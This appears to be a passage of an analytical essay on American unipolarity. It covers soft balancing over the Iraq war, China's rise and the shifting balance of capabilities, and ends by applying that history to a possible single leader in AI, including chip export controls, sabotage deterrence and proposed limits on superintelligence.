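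Russia had money at stake in Iraq, since Saddam's government owed it about $8 billion and had promised the Russian company Lukoil an oil contract worth some $12 billion. But Putin also wanted good relations with Washington. Brooks and Wohlforth think he opposed the Iraq war only once France and Germany were leading the opposition and the risk to Russia was small. Russia kept cooperating with the United States on Afghanistan and arms control.

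France is harder to classify. President Jacques Chirac expected a long occupation of Iraq that would encourage terrorism, and France had a large Muslim population. But until January 2003 he was preparing to join the invasion. French officers discussed sending up to 15,000 troops, and the navy readied its aircraft carrier. He changed course when he learned that Bush would invade whatever the inspectors found. Even then, his government offered to voice its disapproval and stand aside if Washington did not ask for a second resolution. Bush declined because Tony Blair needed the resolution for political reasons at home.

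Paul sees a broader purpose in French policy, which was to use the Security Council, NATO and the European Union to limit what Washington did alone, because Europe was too weak militarily to be a pole. When Chirac announced on television that he would veto the second resolution, he began by saying that he wanted to live in a multipolar world. Brooks and Wohlforth reply that the rest of his sentence was about harmonious relations and the importance of the United Nations, where France has a veto.

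Brooks and Wohlforth accept that French leaders wanted more influence over American decisions in general, not just over Iraq. But a government trying to check American power would hardly have prepared to help expand it, so bargaining is a better description of French policy.

The United States never had the nine votes out of fifteen that it needed to pass a second Security Council resolution on Iraq. Only the United States, Britain, Spain and Bulgaria were certain to vote yes, according to Fandom's *United Nations Security Council and the Iraq War*. In March 2003, MEED's *Debate on second Iraq resolution continues at UN* listed Chile, Mexico, Cameroon, Angola, Guinea and Pakistan as undecided. All six were much weaker than the United States, and several depended on it for trade or aid, but Chile's foreign minister still refused to support the draft as it stood. Britain's official Iraq Inquiry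 later recorded that the British government went to war without the support of a majority of the Council, so the threat of a French veto was not the only obstacle to approval.

### The Turkish vote

The Pentagon wanted to invade Iraq from the north as well as the south, so it needed Turkey's permission to move 62,000 American troops through Turkish territory. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iraq* (2003), the United States offered $6 billion in aid in return, which Turkey could use to support up to $24 billion in loan guarantees.

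Most Turks opposed the war. They remembered the economic losses of 1991 and feared that Iraq's Kurds would set up their own state, which might encourage Kurdish separatists in Turkey. The governing party's leader, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, favoured the deal but let party members vote freely. The army, which usually had great influence, stayed silent.

On 1 March 2003 the resolution got 264 votes, with 250 against and 19 abstentions (Cagaptay 2003, *An Accident on the Road to U.S.-Turkish Cooperation in Iraq*). It failed because the constitution required a majority of the 533 members present, or 267. According to Brooks and Wohlforth, press reports suggested that some members had not understood this rule. Days later, the head of the army announced that he had agreed with the government all along.

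The Turkish refusal is evidence that a democracy can turn down a much stronger ally, even when offered a great deal of money. Pape counted it as soft balancing, but the Turkish government tried to get the American request approved and lost by three votes, so it was not balancing against anyone.

### What the opposition cost Washington

The troops meant for the northern front had to sail around to Kuwait, and most of them missed the invasion. Saddam was able to move units from the north to defend Baghdad. Paul Wolfowitz told Congress during the fighting that an armoured force in northern Iraq would have brought the war closer to its end. Baghdad still fell within three weeks. Rumsfeld later argued that the insurgency would have been smaller if American troops had also come through the Sunni areas from the north, though he had a motive to shift blame away from his own planning.

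The outcome hurt Turkey too. It lost the large aid package, although Congress approved $1 billion after Turkey opened its airspace. Washington also had less reason to consult Turkey about Iraq's Kurds.

The lack of UN approval probably hurt the United States more than the Turkish vote did, because it left fewer countries willing to share the burden. Allies had paid for most of the 1991 war. Between 2003 and early 2007, by contrast, the United States spent about $1.5 billion to transport, feed and equip other countries' troops, according to GAO's *Stabilizing and Rebuilding Iraq* (2007). By May 2007 those countries supplied 12,600 troops, about 8 percent of the foreign force. Foreign donors had pledged $14.9 billion for reconstruction, but roughly 70 percent was loans.

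None of this stopped the invasion, because the United States could invade even if a veto denied it the Security Council's approval. Congress had already authorised the war, Kuwait provided a base, and Britain sent 46,000 troops. No opponent threatened to fight, impose sanctions or leave an alliance. France and Germany began repairing relations with Bush within two years, which also counts against Pape's forecast that soft balancing would lead to harder forms of balancing.

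### China and Russia

Pape's forecast fits China and Russia better. In April 1997 Jiang Zemin and Boris Yeltsin signed a declaration in favour of a "multipolar world". During the Kosovo war two years later, the Russian prime minister proposed a "strategic triangle" with China and India. Paul reports that the proposal failed because the three governments decided that the United States was very unlikely to intervene in their separatist conflicts in Chechnya, Xinjiang and Kashmir.

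In June 2001 China, Russia and four Central Asian states founded the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation to fight Islamist militants and promote trade. A month later China and Russia signed a friendship treaty that included arms sales and energy cooperation but did not require either country to defend the other.

The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation's clearest act of soft balancing came in July 2005, when its members asked the United States to set a date for leaving the Central Asian bases it used for the war in Afghanistan. Uzbekistan ordered the Americans out that month. It had its own reason, because Washington had criticised it for shooting hundreds of protesters in the city of Andijan. Kyrgyzstan wanted the rent from its base and let the Americans stay until 2014.

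In 2001 a Goldman Sachs economist coined the term BRIC for four large developing economies, Brazil, Russia, India and China. Their leaders held their first summit in 2009, and South Africa soon joined, making the group BRICS. The group set up a development bank and has since admitted Egypt, Ethiopia, Iran, the United Arab Emirates and Indonesia. Its members want more influence in world institutions, but they disagree about the United States. India buys American weapons and has a disputed border with China, and the Emirates host American forces. In July 2025 the members condemned the attacks on Iran without naming the United States or Israel.

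China and Russia have become much closer. In February 2022, three weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine, Xi and Putin announced a friendship with "no limits" and jointly opposed further NATO enlargement. Trade between the two countries rose from about $147 billion in 2021 to $240 billion in 2023, and Chinese electronics and machine tools have helped keep Russian arms factories running. But China has not joined the war or promised to fight for Russia.

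Alexander Korolev argues that Russia under Putin has practised hard balancing even though the United States kept its military lead. Russia's rearmament after 2008 and its wars in Georgia and Ukraine support his view, though a desire to control former Soviet republics would explain much of this behaviour. Fear of American intervention more clearly influenced China's long military reform, which aimed to keep American forces away from the Chinese coast.

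Layne suggested in 2006 that China's rise might be gradually fulfilling his prediction that new great powers would emerge. He thought a state could prepare to balance against the leading power by closing the economic gap first and arming later. That describes what China did, but China would have wanted to be rich whoever led the world. The evidence that growth made balancing possible is stronger than the evidence that China pursued growth in order to balance.

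### States that sided with the United States

Many governments moved closer to Washington. Forty-eight countries, from Japan and Australia to Tonga and the Marshall Islands, endorsed the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, and 38 sent troops at some point, according to the US Government Accountability Office. Several East European states were about to join NATO and wanted American protection against Russia. Poland took command of a sector in central Iraq, and its division received two thirds of the $1.5 billion in American support for coalition troops. But the allies' commitment was limited. Spain withdrew its 1,300 troops in 2004 after a change of government, and the allied contingent halved between late 2003 and May 2007.

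Asian governments turned to the United States because China was closer. Japan began a large military build-up in 2022, and Australia agreed in 2021 to buy nuclear-powered submarines from Britain and the United States. The Philippines opened more of its bases to American forces in 2023. In Europe, Finland and Sweden gave up neutrality to join NATO. Brooks and Wohlforth had predicted in 2002 that a rising power would alarm its neighbours first.

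American policy can still push partners away. In August 2025 Trump put 50 percent tariffs on many Indian goods, partly because India bought Russian oil. Days later the Indian prime minister made his first trip to China in seven years to attend a Shanghai Cooperation Organisation summit.

### How the lead shrank

These approximate figures come mainly from the World Bank for output, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute for military spending, and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, for research. "Purchasing power" means the estimate adjusts for lower prices in China.

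| Measure | 2000 | 2010 | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| American share of world output, market prices | 30% | 23% | 26% (2024) |
| China's output as a share of America's, market prices | 12% | 40% | 64% (2024) |
| China's output as a share of America's, purchasing power | 36% | 82% | 130% (2024) |
| American share of world military spending | 37% | 43% | 37% (2024) |
| China's military spending as a share of America's | 8% | 15% | 31% (2024) |
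| China's share of merchant ships built, by tonnage | 5% | over a third | over half (2024) |
| China's research spending as a share of America's, purchasing power | 12% | about half | 96% (2023) |

The American share of world output has fallen only a little since 2000, and its share of military spending is unchanged. The American lead shrank because one country, China, grew very quickly. In 2000 the second-largest economy was Japan's, at about half the size of the American one, so the gap between first and second place has narrowed less than the gap between the United States and China.

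China pays for imported oil and foreign loans at market prices, but it pays its soldiers and shipyard workers Chinese wages. The higher estimate of its output, which adjusts for purchasing power, is therefore a better guide to what it can build at home. At market prices, China's output reached about three quarters of America's in 2021, but the ratio then fell because China's property market slumped, the yuan weakened and American prices rose quickly.

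Estimates of Chinese military spending are particularly uncertain. One American estimate for 2022, which added hidden items and adjusted for Chinese prices and wages, put it above $700 billion, more than twice the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's figure. The United States also has to spread its forces over several regions, while China can concentrate on one.

The United States had no lead in merchant shipbuilding, and its yards have built less than 1 percent of the world's tonnage throughout the period. In 2024 one Chinese state company built more tonnage than American yards had built since 1945. Shipbuilding capacity matters in a long war, when a country has to replace and repair its ships. China's navy already has more ships than America's, although American ships are larger on average and include eleven large carriers to China's three.

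### Four causes

Gideon Rose, in *After Hegemony* (2026), blames the trouble in the American-led order on costly wars, the 2008 financial crisis, bitter domestic politics, and rivals that grew and armed while allies stagnated. Only one of these causes can explain most of what the table shows.

Between 2000 and 2024 China's output in dollars grew about fifteenfold, while America's nearly tripled. If China had grown only as fast as the United States, its economy would still be about an eighth the size of America's, and it could not have paid for its present navy or research. Most of the growth came from workers leaving farms for factories and from very high domestic investment, though American trade policy also helped.

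The wars explain less of the economic shift. Brown University's Costs of War project puts the total cost of American wars after September 2001 at about $8 trillion, including future care for veterans. That is a little over 2 percent of American economic output in the twenty years that followed. Saving the money would not have slowed China's growth, though it could have bought many more ships. The wars did more to change what Americans were willing to do. Rose thinks they damaged the country's reputation for military competence and turned voters against an active role abroad. They also distracted officials and soldiers while China was building missiles.

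The financial crisis, which began in American mortgage lending, may have brought forward China's gains on the United States by a few years. China's output rose from about 24 percent of America's in 2007 to 40 percent in 2010, then made a similar gain to reach 57 percent by 2013, when the American economy was growing again. The crisis weakened America's European allies more than America itself because it hurt them for longer. It also convinced many Chinese officials that they had little to learn from Western finance.

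Domestic politics has so far affected how the United States uses its capabilities more than how large they are. Charles Kupchan, in *Between Two Orders* (2026), links the backlash against foreign commitments to automation and inequality. The richest tenth of American households now own over two thirds of the country's wealth. Wertheim would add that Americans had accepted primacy only while it required little of them. Borrowing is also starting to limit capability, since in 2024 the federal government spent more on interest than on defence. Foreign governments now have to assume that the next president may cancel this one's promises.

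### One pole, two or several?

In January 2025 Marco Rubio, Trump's new secretary of state, called the unipolar period an anomaly and said the world was returning to several great powers. Brooks and Wohlforth had rejected that view in a 2023 article in Foreign Affairs, *The Myth of Multipolarity*. They conceded that the "total" unipolarity of the 1990s had given way to a "partial" kind, in which China could make American operations near its coast very dangerous. But they found that China had more than a third of the American total in only two of thirteen kinds of equipment for operating across the world's seas, skies and space, which ranged from nuclear attack submarines to heavy transport aircraft. They also reported that American firms earned 53 percent of the world's profits in high technology and Chinese firms 6 percent.

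The Norwegian political scientist Øystein Tunsjø sees two poles today, the United States and China. In his view, China does not have to equal the United States to be a pole, because the Soviet Union never did. By a common historical estimate, Soviet output in 1950 was about a third of America's, yet nearly everyone describes that world as bipolar. Tunsjø judges polarity by how far the top two countries are ahead of everyone else. Germany now has the third-largest economy, and it is about a quarter the size of China's.

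Mearsheimer counts three great powers, including Russia. He considers a state a great power if it could put up a serious fight against the strongest one, and Russia's nuclear weapons help it qualify. But Russia also had those weapons in 1995, when hardly anyone called it a pole.

The United States and its democratic allies produced almost 70 percent of the world's output after the Cold War, and Kupchan expects them to produce less than 40 percent by 2060. He predicts that China, India and Indonesia will probably be three of the four largest economies in the second half of the century. If most of the share the West loses goes to China, however, the result is two poles rather than several. His forecast of a multipolar world depends on India and others turning large populations into usable power, and on trends continuing for decades.

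There is little evidence that the world now has several poles. Whether it has one or two depends on the region. China might beat the United States around Taiwan, but no great power tried to stop the United States when it fought Iran in 2026. Unipolarity probably ended during the 2010s under the strict definition, which requires one state to have far more capability than any other, though no other state can yet act outside its own region as the United States does.

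Trump's National Security Strategy of December 2025 rejects global domination as an aim and treats American dominance as a mistake rather than something the country lost. It blames foreign policy elites for seeking "permanent American domination of the entire world." But it also calls for the world's most powerful military, a military advantage large enough to deter a war over Taiwan, and an end to outside powers' influence in the Americas. It would prevent other states from dominating the world and, in some cases, a region, which is close to what Cheney wrote in 1993. Trump went to war with Iran less than three months after publishing the strategy.

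Kupchan agrees with Trump that the old order has to go but thinks Trump is building nothing to replace it. He wants Washington to work out rules that democracies and autocracies can both accept. Rose is more reluctant to give up the old order. He credits it with unprecedented peace among the great powers and points out that the United States will still have to keep trade moving and avoid war with its rivals, with fewer partners to help.

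## What the record suggests about a single leader in AI

Several writers on AI think that one country, or a company it protects, could get as far ahead of everyone else as the United States was in the 1990s. No such leader exists yet. Some of these writers cite the American record, while others borrow only the word "unipolar" or reason from the Cold War.

### Hopes for a benevolent leader

Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the largest American AI companies. In a 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, he proposed an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would gain a lead by securing its supply of chips, building AI quickly and keeping chips from its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to become militarily superior, and would share the benefits with countries that supported its efforts to promote democracy. Amodei compares this sharing to Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's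 offer of civilian nuclear technology, and hopes for an "eternal 1991".

Evidence from the 1990s partly supports him. Most rich democracies stayed allied with the United States, and former communist countries pressed to join them. But Washington was worse at using benefits to change how other governments behaved. Congress would not pay for the reactors that Clinton's negotiators had promised North Korea, and China grew rich through trade without loosening one-party rule.

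In January 2025 Amodei wrote that the world might be "unipolar", at least for a time, if China could not get millions of chips. He cited no events from the post-1991 unipolar period in that piece, so the comparison is only implied.

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could be as decisive as the coalition's advantage over Iraq in the Gulf War. Biddle's simulation of that war is a reason for doubt, because American technology produced a rout only when the Iraqis also made serious mistakes. A country that can compete in AI would probably make fewer. Superintelligence might be a much greater advantage than the thermal sights the Americans had, but the Gulf War is not evidence that it would be.

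Other AI safety writers hope that a dominant power would use its lead to slow down. They argue that once nobody could threaten it, it could no longer use a race to justify building ever more capable systems. It could use AI just capable enough to keep the peace and stop anyone from building superintelligence, then wait for decades while people worked out how to go further safely.

This plan needs a much stronger leader than the United States was in 2000. The United States could not have forced Russia or China to give up a weapons programme, because either could have answered with nuclear weapons. The American record is more useful for judging whether a leader without rivals would want to slow down, and on that question it is mixed. After the Cold War the United States cut its troops by more than a third and stopped testing nuclear weapons. But it cut military research much less than weapons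 purchases, and Cheney's planners wanted to stay ahead even though they saw no rival.

### Dominance without control

Sceptics point to the limits of American power in the same decade. At the height of its power the United States left Somalia after losing eighteen soldiers in one battle, did little about Russia's war in Chechnya, and could not stop India and Pakistan from testing nuclear weapons. Later it lost a twenty-year war in Afghanistan against a much weaker enemy. Sceptics conclude that winning a race to advanced AI would not let a country decide what everyone else does with the technology.

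Somalia and Chechnya show a lack of American interest more than a lack of American power, and an AI leader might care far more about a rival's AI programme. India and Pakistan are better evidence of the limits of primacy, because Washington did try to deter them from pursuing nuclear weapons. Both governments thought the bomb was worth the penalties, and some governments would probably think the same about advanced AI.

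In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect rivals to act before a leader has won. A state that saw a rival close to controlling superintelligence would spy on the project, then sabotage it with cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. If every major power can do this, none can safely try for a monopoly. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and take the idea from Cold War nuclear deterrence, not from the 1990s.

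No great power launched a preventive attack on the United States while it was the only superpower. The United States and Israel did launch such attacks, against weaker states. As Paul argued, the other major powers did not fear for their survival, partly because several had nuclear weapons. An AI leader could take away that reassurance if its systems could find hidden missiles and submarines or intercept most warheads. Russia and China would then have a reason to attack early that they did not have in 1995.

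### From non-proliferation to chip controls

Aschenbrenner also used non-proliferation as a model. He wrote that the United States offered other countries help with peaceful nuclear technology if they accepted a non-proliferation system backed by its military power, and that an AI leader should enforce safety rules in the same way. His argument assumes that a leader will try to keep a dangerous technology from others and can succeed.

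The nuclear record supports the first assumption well. Washington opposed new nuclear states before and after 1991, including friendly ones, though it made exceptions when it wanted something else more. Its opposition succeeded only when there were few suppliers, cheating could be detected, and the states concerned needed American trade or protection.

AI chips have few suppliers. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the advanced ones, and TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures them. The United States can therefore restrict chip sales between foreigners, much as it can restrict their dollar payments. But its policy has changed direction several times, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) and other accounts show.

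| Date | What the United States did |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricted exports of advanced chips to China |
| January 2025 | Announced a worldwide licensing system that also covered some model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model |
| May 2025 | Said it would not enforce that system |
| January 2026 | Began considering applications to sell China the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip, one by one |
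| November 2026 | Restricted chips for data centres that serve Chinese companies, and cancelled most of the January 2025 system |

The latest rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Before then, Chinese companies could use American chips without importing them by renting time in data centres elsewhere. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, said the rule was meant to close this route. Exporters now need a licence if they know a data centre will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Total processing performance is a chip's operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the limit.

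The rule also requires licences for most sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the commerce secretary had found a "higher-than-normal risk" that buyers there would pass chips on.

The rented data centres show why AI is harder to control than plutonium. Making plutonium takes a reactor and a reprocessing plant, which inspectors can visit. But a company can use a chip in Malaysia from an office in Shanghai, and anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy them at almost no cost. The November rule also removed the unenforced American controls on exporting weights.

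Washington has also made exceptions to its chip export controls. Trump agreed to sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China after a summit with Xi Jinping in 2025 and months of lobbying by the company. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that the head of the department's Bureau of Industry and Security had pressed his staff to approve sales faster.

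Then China itself held back the chips. In July 2026 the same official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026). In August Beijing let in the first deliveries for two companies, but most of what each was allowed to buy had to stay outside the mainland (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). By November about 600,000 chips were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, and Nvidia had stopped shipping without saying why (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). A government trying to build a nuclear bomb would hardly have turned away plutonium, but China wanted to end its dependence on American chips, and had good reason to after Washington had shown it could cut them off.

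China also differs from the states that non-proliferation stopped. South Korea and Taiwan gave up their nuclear programmes because they relied on American protection. The Soviet Union did not rely on it, and tested a bomb four years after the United States. China resembles the Soviet Union more closely, since it is already the second power in AI. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty also got something for their promises, whereas Washington has offered China nothing in return for staying behind. The nuclear record therefore suggests that an AI leader could keep the technology from many smaller states, at least while AI depends on scarce chips, but could only delay its strongest rival.

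### Would rivals believe a promise?

An AI leader might promise not to use its lead against other countries, or to stop at a certain level of capability. Moscow's experience suggests that rivals would not rely on such a promise for long. American and German officials gave vague spoken assurances about NATO in 1990, then left office, and their successors supported enlarging the alliance.

Misplaced trust could be much more dangerous with AI. NATO enlargement reduced Russia's influence, but Russia kept its nuclear weapons and had decades to rebuild its army. A state that wrongly trusted an AI leader might never get a chance to recover.

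A rival deciding whether to sabotage the leader's project faces a calculation like the one Debs and Monteiro describe for preventive war. Suppose the rival expects to lose 100 if the leader breaks its promise and 5 if it sabotages the project, and expects the sabotage to work. It will hold back only if it is at least 95 percent sure that the leader will keep its word. If the leader can retaliate hard enough to raise the loss from sabotage to 40, the rival needs to be only 60 percent sure. Nuclear weapons on both sides make sabotage more dangerous, so an uncertain promise is more likely to be enough.

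The promise would be hard to check. Outsiders can count chips and measure a data centre's electricity use, but they can't easily see a better training method, and companies don't release all their best models.

Rivals responded when the United States showed restraint through actions and not only statements. Bush began withdrawing tactical nuclear weapons in 1991 without waiting for Moscow, and Gorbachev answered within eight days. Germany has kept to the written limits on foreign troops in its east. An AI leader that shut down part of its computing power under inspection would be easier to believe than one that only announced good intentions, though a secret advance in methods could still undo the effect of the shutdown.

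Washington and Beijing are already arguing about assurances on AI chips. After the November rule, China's commerce ministry said that the United States had departed from "the important consensus reached by the two heads of state" (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026) and threatened countermeasures. The ministry named no written term that the rule had broken. Trump and Xi were due to meet again within days (Stanciuc, *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*, 2026), so Beijing also had a bargaining reason to complain. Still, this is the same kind of dispute as the one over NATO, and it took about a year to develop.

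### How long an AI lead might last

The American lead over China took more than twenty years to shrink. In AI, even a lead of a few months could matter, because the technology changes quickly.

A lead of a few months also represents more progress than it used to. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on the group's combined index of AI tests rose almost twice as fast in the last two years as in the two before. At that rate, a three-month lead would equal nearly six months of progress at the earlier speed.

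In May 2025 the United States had about 75 percent of the world's computing capacity in AI chip clusters and China had 15 percent, according to Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*. That five-to-one ratio is close to the ratio of American to Russian military spending in 2000. The gap in models was narrower, with forty notable American models and fifteen Chinese ones in 2024 by Segal's count. These counts are a poor measure of quality, but they suggest that ideas still spread quickly enough to make up for part of the gap in computing power.

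*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a study for RAND, models competition between a leader and a follower to find out when an early lead fades and when it grows. In the model, better AI leads to wider use, companies learn from that use and improve the AI further, and the profits pay for more data centres. Meanwhile, the follower copies the leader and invests.

The size of the lead depends heavily on the balance between these forces, as a simplified model shows. Suppose the leader starts 10 points ahead, and copying removes 30 percent of the gap each year. If learning and reinvestment add back 20 percent, the gap shrinks by 10 percent a year, to about 3.5 points after ten years. If they add back 40 percent, it grows by 10 percent a year, to about 26 points.

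Sytsma calls the second outcome a decisive economic advantage. Wide use of AI and reinvestment can be enough to produce it, even if AI does not rapidly improve itself. To classify severe cases, he looked for income gaps of 100 to 1. In 2000 the American economy was only about eight times the size of China's, so the unipolar period offers no example of a lead that large. He also separates the capacity to dominate from the intention, just as the definition of unipolarity separates capability from conduct.

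Sytsma's model assumes that AI can replace all human labour and works reliably, so it is better at showing what could happen than how likely it is. He also found that a follower can do much more to stop a growing lead if it acts early. This strengthens the argument of Hendrycks and his co-authors, because a rival that waited for clear proof might wait too long, so it would have to decide on weak evidence, as Bush did about Iraq. China took almost 25 years to reorganise its forces after the Gulf War, but a country that fell behind in AI might not have even a few years to respond.

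### An offer to limit AI

At least one leading developer now says it wants limits on its own AI. On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, proposed that AI companies agree on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argued that the need to keep people in control is a reason both to build AI and to limit it. Companies would have to show that their safeguards worked before each increase in capability. Faisal's *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (2026) reports that the limits could loosen as safety methods and people's own abilities improved.

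Any such agreement needs a common measure. A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text (Stanciuc 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). A model that typically gives the correct next word a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8, and a lower score is better.

Companies could comply with a limit on perplexity and still make their models more capable through reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results and can work without improving its predictions of text. Arms control had a similar problem in the 1970s, when the superpowers limited the number of their missiles and then put more warheads on each one.

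The proposal resembles strategic restraint, but no single leader is offering to limit itself. OpenAI wants its competitors to accept the same limits, which would also protect it from falling behind. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* expected that getting all the leading developers to agree would be very hard for OpenAI. Bush, by contrast, acted first in 1991 and then invited Moscow to follow.

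OpenAI and its competitors are also companies, so a foreign government would have to ask whether Washington would let them keep such a promise. According to Segal, private American investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, while federal spending on non-military AI research was about $3.3 billion the following year. The government therefore depends on these companies for the technology, but it can also put pressure on them. When Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk, even while American forces were using its model in operations against Iran. If Washington decided that slowing down would help China, an agreement among American companies would probably not hold.
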